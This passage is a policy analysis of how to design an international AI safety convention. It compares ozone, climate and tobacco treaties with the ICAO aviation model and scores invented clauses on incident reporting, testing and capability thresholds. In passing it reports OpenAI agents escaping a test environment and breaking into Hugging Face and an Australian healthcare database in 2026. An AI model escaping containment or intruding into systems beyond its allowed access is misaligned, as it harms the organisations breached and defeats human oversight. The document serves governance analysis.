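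The biggest omission from this calculation is that a voluntary text may be strengthened later. If it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming binding without losing any members, its expected cut in risk rises from 9% to 12.6%, and a text that is binding from the start would need to cover about 25% of development to match it. But if signing the voluntary text makes governments less likely to negotiate a binding one, that counts against the voluntary text. The case for a weak, popular first text therefore depends heavily on how often such texts later become binding.

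### How long specific duties took

The ozone, climate and tobacco conventions are the obvious places to look, and their timetables were very different.

| Subject | Convention adopted | Specific duties adopted | Duties in force | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987, in the Montreal Protocol | January 1989 | Under 4 years |
| Climate | May 1992 | December 1997, in the Kyoto Protocol | February 2005 | Nearly 13 years |
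| Tobacco | May 2003 | May 2003, in the convention itself | February 2005 | Under 2 years |
| Tobacco smuggling | May 2003 | November 2012, in a protocol | September 2018 | Over 15 years |

The ozone negotiations had several advantages. The conference that adopted the empty convention in 1985 also called for more talks on a CFC protocol, with a target date of 1987. Two months later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest could hope to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and later set up a fund to help them.

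The Montreal Protocol didn't need every country to join at the start. Gehring notes that only 25 states and the European Community signed at once, but they included most of the major polluters. According to Gilligan, the protocol's members accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption by the time it took effect.

The climate convention required its members to review at their first meeting whether their duties were adequate. In Berlin in 1995, they decided that the duties weren't and set a 1997 deadline for agreeing on better ones. Exempting developing countries from new targets helped them reach this decision, but it was also why the Senate objected. Fossil fuels also had far more users than CFCs and no cheap substitute. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments let each country set its own target, with no legal duty to reach it. They gained members by giving up some of Kyoto's legal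 force, and almost every country joined.

Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describe the World Health Organization's original approach to the tobacco convention as incremental, with protocols to follow. But governments put many of the specific duties in the convention itself. For example, health warnings have to cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a packet within three years, and parties have to ban tobacco advertising within five years where their constitutions allow it. Many countries already had such laws, and the evidence that smoking kills was overwhelming. The treaty also requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests, whereas Singapore usually invites AI companies to help write the rules.

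This is close to the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend for AI, with firm duties where governments already agree. Such duties may demand less change than they appear to, since a government that already required warnings on cigarettes gave up little by promising to require them.

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has only a handful of major producers, and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems might prompt states to act, as the Antarctic ozone hole did. But a developer that gives up its most capable model has no harmless substitute to sell. AI is also changing much faster than the ozone problem did. If states had adopted an AI convention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had then matched the ozone timetable, the first specific duties would have taken effect around the end of August 2026, after those break-ins.

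### Whether a weak first text is a step or a substitute

A weak convention can prepare the way for a strong protocol. It gives governments regular meetings, shared data and a secretariat, so they already have a forum for negotiating when a crisis makes them willing to act. But a weak convention can also take the place of a stronger treaty. Ministers who signed it can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can cite its mild standards as proof that they need no further rules.

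Ozone is the favourite example of people who believe weak treaties can be strengthened in steps, but it is probably not typical. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, looked at 21 environmental agreements and doubted that weak texts reliably lead to deeper cooperation. He thinks changes in relative prices, for instance, matter more than years of discussion among members. That fits ozone, where substitutes made it cheaper to agree.

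In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups struggle to agree on deep commitments in their first trade deal, but they expect follow-up deals to avoid this problem. Deep commitments are easier to reach in trade than in AI safety, though, because a country that refuses to open its market can lose access to the others'.

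A weak treaty can also stay weak for decades until somebody changes what it regulates. Downs and colleagues recount how governments tried from 1954 to stop oil tankers from dumping oily water at sea. Discharges stayed between three and thirty times the legal limit because nobody could watch every ship. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had these tanks and detain it if it didn't, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. A drafter who couldn't get a strong duty to "manage risks" might do better with a duty to keep logs or maintain a shutdown mechanism, which an evaluator could check.

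The ozone and climate texts both came with a schedule for further negotiations, and a drafter can propose one even when no government will yet accept strict duties. The Montreal Protocol went further by letting its members tighten limits on chemicals it already lists by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. In practice members have decided by consensus, but a government that wants to hold out knows it could be outvoted. Singapore could put a similar clause in a convention whose first duties were mild. Governments that expected to be in the minority would then fight the voting rule as hard as they would have fought strict duties.

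## Judging a draft clause by clause

The civil aviation treaty is a useful standard for judging a Singapore draft because it is about halfway between Singapore's voluntary frameworks and what frontier-risk advocates want. It imposes binding duties but gives states a formal way to depart from many of them. Since 1944, it has also let a majority of states tighten its technical rules. Josephine Teo and Lawrence Wong have both cited civil aviation as a model for AI.

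### How the aviation treaty works

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The treaty contains very little about how to build or fly an aircraft. In Article 37, states agree to work together towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their rules. ICAO writes the technical standards and publishes them as annexes.

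A new annex needs a two-thirds vote of ICAO's Council, a group of states that the full membership elects. It normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of all member states object, so a government that does nothing accepts the new rule. Changing the treaty itself takes far longer. ICAO's assembly adopted an amendment opposing the use of weapons against civil aircraft in May 1984, and it came into force in October 1998, according to a note in ICAO's edition of the convention.

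Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule. The state doesn't need permission, but it must notify ICAO, which tells every other member. Other states have to recognise a foreign aircraft's safety certificate only if the rules behind it meet the international minimum, and they can keep out an aircraft that falls short. A government is free to set lower standards, but its airlines may then have trouble flying abroad.

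The duty to investigate accidents is firmer. Under Article 26, if an aircraft from one member state has an accident in another and someone dies or is seriously hurt, the country where it happened must hold an inquiry and share the findings with the state where the aircraft is registered. But that country has to follow ICAO's procedure only "so far as its laws permit".

Annex 13 fills in the details, which IATA and IFALPA, the international associations of airlines and pilots, summarise in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator. The countries where companies designed, built and operated the aircraft can take part and must promptly supply relevant information. If the country where the accident happened does not investigate, one of the others can ask to take over, and should go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days. An investigation's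 only purpose is to prevent more accidents, and investigators don't assign blame or liability, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

Since 1999 ICAO has also run compulsory audits, and by January 2025 it had audited or otherwise checked 187 countries. Its auditors examine governments, not airlines, and a government's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which they find it satisfactory. Governments must also answer ICAO's written requests for information. If a government creates an immediate risk by letting an airline operate below the minimum standards, ICAO informs all the other members.

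The results are mediocre. ICAO (2025) told its assembly that the average score was 67.71% at the end of 2024, and that accident investigation scored lowest of any subject, at 56.05%. FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026) gives a more recent average of 70%. Six countries, including Russia, had unresolved serious safety concerns. Governments had also asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's separate security audits over three years, often at very short notice. Flying is still very safe, so a treaty can evidently do a lot of good without full compliance.

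ICAO's Council can also settle disputes between states. If an airline defies a final decision, every member must keep it out of its airspace, and a state that defaults loses its vote. The Council has seldom used these powers. Most of the pressure to comply comes from publicity and the fear of losing access to foreign airports.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Countries can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, but an AI model is harder to keep out because people can use it over the internet, and anyone can copy its weights once the developer publishes them. A government could still forbid local companies to buy an untested model. But a country that relies on American models, as Singapore does, would hurt its own economy by refusing them.

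A model can also do damage before its developer releases it. Lee reported that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, had escaped from a test environment. A check at the border or before release would have come too late.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recommends aviation as a useful example but concedes that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness. It also calls pre-deployment audit "a moving target" because capabilities change so quickly. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a Chinese-led expert report, contrasts international negotiations that take years with AI systems that change every month or even every week. It praises ICAO's standards and audits but concludes that AI governance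 can't simply copy existing institutions. Annexes that take effect in three months would help with the speed, but their contents would still have to be agreed on.

The Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft. The exclusion is workable because a fighter jet is a different machine from an airliner, but a bank and an army can use the same AI model. If an AI treaty copied the exclusion, a government could exempt a dangerous model by calling it a military project.

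ICAO's audits also depend on each government having a regulator to audit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested that an AI body could monitor national rules the way ICAO does. But most countries, including Singapore, do not license frontier developers, so the auditors would at first have very little to examine. A treaty would have to require states to set up national regulators before audits would make sense.

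The most serious difference is whether people can learn from an accident. Aviation became safe partly because people investigated crashes and changed the rules, but frontier-risk advocates worry about an AI accident so large that nobody would get a second chance. Investigating incidents afterwards works well for break-ins and hospital errors, and near misses could give useful warning of something worse, but it can't be the only protection against losing control of a very capable model.

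The comparison works best for investigations. Under a rule like Annex 13, Australia would have led the investigation into the OpenAI agent's breach of its healthcare database, and the United States, as the country of the model's designer, would have had to supply information. That would be a valuable right for a country that uses foreign models.

Such investigations would need some protection from companies and ministries. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating reporting from liability, and keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart. Otherwise companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicise them. By this standard, Singapore would need an investigator separate from IMDA.

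### How to score a clause

The scale below runs from 0 to 3 for each of obligation, precision and delegation. Each score covers only what the clause itself provides, so powers granted elsewhere in the treaty don't count.

| Score | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Invites or encourages | Gives only a general aim | No role for an outside body |
| 1 | Requires an attempt, as in "shall endeavour to" | Names an action but leaves most details open | A body collects or shares information |
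| 2 | Binds, but a state can depart from part of it by giving notice | Settles most of who, what and when | A body audits states or updates the rules |
| 3 | Binds, with no such exit | Leaves little to interpret | A body makes decisions that states or developers must follow |

The nine clauses below are invented, and no government has proposed them. The voluntary versions follow Singapore's domestic method, the aviation versions follow the Chicago Convention, and the strict versions are close to the advocates' demands. A "Party" is a state that has joined the treaty, the "Council" is a group of states that the Parties elect, and the "Agency" is an international inspectorate. The clauses assume that another article defines a frontier AI model.

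### Incident reporting

| Version | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | "Parties are encouraged to exchange reports of serious AI failures and near misses, using the form in Annex A and leaving out any information they consider sensitive." |
| Aviation | "Each Party shall require developers and users of frontier AI models to report the incidents in Annex A to a national authority within 72 hours. The Party where the harm occurs shall investigate through a body independent of AI companies and regulators, and shall publish its findings within 12 months. The developer's home Party shall supply the information that the investigators request. The Secretariat shall keep a register of findings. A Party that departs from Annex A shall notify the Secretariat, which shall inform all other Parties." |
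| Strict | "Each Party shall ensure that developers report the incidents in Annex A to the Agency within 24 hours, and report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research. The Agency may inspect a developer's premises, models and records, and may order it to suspend a model during an investigation." |

The voluntary version gets 0 for obligation because it only encourages states to act. It gets 1 for precision because it has a common form, but it sets no deadline and lets each state decide which failures are serious and which details are too sensitive to share. It gets 0 for delegation because nobody outside the participating governments has a role. This version is close to the pilot that Wong proposed in October 2026.

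The aviation version gets 2 for obligation because a state can shorten the list of incidents by giving notice. It gets 3 for precision because it specifies who reports, to whom and by when. It gets only 1 for delegation because the Secretariat keeps records and passes on notices. This matches the original, since ICAO doesn't normally take part in accident investigations. A sentence letting the Secretariat audit each country's reporting system would raise the delegation score to 2.

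The strict version scores 3 on every measure. It allows no exit, sets exact deadlines, and lets the Agency order a developer to suspend a model. The quarterly report comes from the advocates' proposals.

### Pre-deployment testing

| Version | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | "Developers are encouraged to test each frontier AI model before release by the method in ISO/IEC 42119-8, and to complete the checklist in Annex B. They may decide whether to share the results." |
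| Aviation | "No Party shall allow a developer in its territory to release a frontier AI model until a national authority certifies that an independent evaluator has run the tests in Annex B. The Council may amend Annex B by a two-thirds vote, and the amendment shall take effect after three months unless a majority of Parties object. A Party that departs from a test shall notify the Council, and other Parties may then refuse the model." |
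| Strict | "No Party shall allow the release of a frontier AI model without the Agency's written approval. At least 90 days before release, the developer shall give the Agency's inspectors access to the model's weights and training records, and shall show that the risk of catastrophic harm is acceptably low." |

The voluntary version again scores 0 for both obligation and delegation, but 2 for precision. If ISO finishes the standard, a developer that followed this version would know exactly how to run the tests, but not what result would be good enough.

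The aviation version scores 2 on all three measures. It binds states but lets them depart from a test by giving notice. It specifies the tests and who runs them but sets no pass mark, so a model could do badly and still get its certificate. The Council can update the tests, which counts as moderate delegation, but each country's authority decides whether a release goes ahead.

The strict version scores 3 for both obligation and delegation, because nothing can be released without the Agency's approval. It scores only 2 for precision. The access rules are exact, but "acceptably low" has no agreed meaning, so the Agency would have to use its judgement. Some governments would find this discretion more worrying than even a demanding rule that was exact.

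Annex B could be identical in the voluntary and aviation versions, so negotiators who wanted a stronger treaty could keep Singapore's annex and rewrite the sentence that refers to it.

### Action when a model crosses a capability threshold

| Version | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | "Each Party shall endeavour to ensure that developers consider additional safeguards when their own evaluations suggest that a model has crossed an important capability threshold." |
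| Aviation | "When a national authority finds that a model has crossed a threshold in Annex C, the Party shall ensure within 30 days that the developer applies the safeguards in that Annex, including limits on access, activity logs and a means of shutting the model down. The Party shall notify the Council, which shall convene all Parties within 14 days. The Council may amend Annex C by a two-thirds vote. A Party that applies different safeguards shall notify the Council." |
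| Strict | "A model crosses the threshold when its training exceeds 10²⁴ operations, or when the Agency finds that it has an ability in Annex C. Each Party shall ensure that the developer then stops training and using the model immediately. Work may resume only with the Agency's permission. The Agency may inspect any facility on 24 hours' notice." |

The voluntary version is the weakest of the nine, even though it contains the word "shall". It gets 1 for obligation because a state must at least try. But the state only has to try to make developers "consider" something, and the clause doesn't specify the threshold or the safeguards, so it gets 0 for precision. It also gets 0 for delegation because developers evaluate themselves.

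The aviation version scores 2 for obligation because a state can use different safeguards if it gives notice. It also scores 2 for precision because the deadlines and safeguards are clear, but the finding that triggers them depends on tests that are still unreliable. It scores 2 for delegation because the Council can change the thresholds. The safeguards resemble those Tan Kiat How listed in September. Lee reported him as saying that they should increasingly be part of a system's design where serious risks are foreseeable.

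The strict version scores 3 on all three measures. Inspectors can count training operations, so a developer can't argue about whether it has crossed the threshold. But the count measures capability only roughly.

### What the two powers might accept

The last two columns of the table are inferences from each government's general statements.

| Subject | Version | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | United States | China |
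|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Voluntary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Probably | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Aviation | 2 | 3 | 1 | No | Possibly |
| Incident reporting | Strict | 3 | 3 | 3 | No | Unlikely |
| Testing | Voluntary | 0 | 2 | 0 | Probably | Yes |
| Testing | Aviation | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | Possibly |
| Testing | Strict | 3 | 2 | 3 | No | Unlikely |
| Capability threshold | Voluntary | 1 | 0 | 0 | Doubtful | Yes |
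| Capability threshold | Aviation | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | Possibly |
| Capability threshold | Strict | 3 | 3 | 3 | No | Unlikely |

Donald Trump's opposition to international regulation of AI rules out the aviation and strict versions of every clause. His government might accept the voluntary clauses on incidents and testing, which it has been willing to discuss with China, but it might still refuse to put them in a UN treaty. It is less likely to accept the voluntary threshold clause, because that clause creates a duty, even if a weak one.

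The United States seems to object to international rules for AI rather than to the aviation method. It belongs to the Chicago Convention and, like China and Singapore, lends experts to ICAO for long periods to work on its audits. A later president who wanted an AI treaty could therefore point out that Americans have lived with such a system for 80 years.

China's support for a leading UN role fits all three voluntary versions and doesn't exclude the aviation ones. Chinese regulators already assess AI services before release and would continue to do so under the aviation versions. The World Internet Conference report also favours a UN-centred system and suggests that AI governance could learn from aviation's common standards and accident investigations. Its contributors include people from Alibaba and Tencent, but it isn't a government statement. Beijing would probably find it hardest to give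 foreign investigators information about a Chinese model. Nothing in its public position suggests that it would let an international agency inspect laboratories or stop a release.

### Signs of an inherited voluntary approach

Four features would suggest that Singapore's domestic habits had carried over into a draft:

- The main duties use "should" or "are encouraged to". The San Marino Civil Aviation Authority's *CAR ACC* (2025), a set of national rules based on Annex 13, defines "shall" as a requirement, "should" as a recommendation and "may" as discretion. An AI treaty could usefully include the same definitions.
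- Developers or states assess themselves, and nobody else checks the answers.
- The duties have no deadline, or the deadline is "as appropriate".
- Outsiders can examine a model only if its developer agrees.

Any one of these features can appear in a good treaty. Annex 13 says that states "shall" investigate accidents but "should" publish a preliminary report within 30 days when an accident attracts public attention. Weak wording matters more when it applies to the main duty than when it applies to a detail. A testing clause with all four features would be AI Verify in treaty form, though a chair might have written it that way to satisfy Washington.

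### Signs that a text can get stronger

A mild draft deserves more credit if it contains the means to strengthen it:

- **Fixed review dates.** The text should name a year and a decision that the parties must take by then.
- **Majority adoption of annexes.** No single government can then block a new test or threshold. But if the main clause only encourages developers to follow an annex, the majority can do no more than write longer recommendations.
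- **A standing technical body.** The Chicago Convention created a permanent commission of aviation experts, whom states nominate, to propose changes to the annexes. An AI treaty would need something similar, with its own budget. ICAO's audits increasingly depend on voluntary money and borrowed staff, which makes it harder to plan them.

These features are easy to miss because they tend to come among the procedural articles near the end of a treaty. In a Singapore draft, they could matter more than the wording of the first testing clause.

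### Two easy mistakes

A convention can only be judged by reading its duties one at a time, because the word "convention" doesn't prove that a treaty is strong. All three voluntary clauses could go into a UN convention that every country ratified, and no developer would have to do anything. Even the Chicago Convention has optional parts. Under Article 69, ICAO's Council can recommend improvements to a country's airports, but a country that ignores the advice has not broken the treaty.

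A voluntary trial can lead to compulsory rules, so it would be a mistake to treat one as proof that a draft is weak. ICAO's compulsory audits began as a voluntary programme in 1996, according to its *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. ICAO kept the results confidential. It made 67 assessments in two years and found that poor government supervision was a worldwide problem. National aviation chiefs recommended compulsory audits in 1997, the assembly agreed in 1998, and the new programme started in January 1999. Every state had to sign the same agreement without changes, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. ICAO later began to share full audit reports with all its members.

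So a pilot can lead to binding rules in about three years, but ICAO's had two advantages that Wong's lacks. The states that volunteered were already bound by the Chicago Convention, so the assessments tested whether they were complying with it. ICAO also had an assembly that could vote to make the programme compulsory and fund it. Wong's pilot would collect reports on behaviour that no treaty yet regulates, and its participants would have no such assembly. If a Singapore draft includes a pilot, the clause to look for is one requiring a named body to decide, by a fixed date, whether to make the pilot compulsory.
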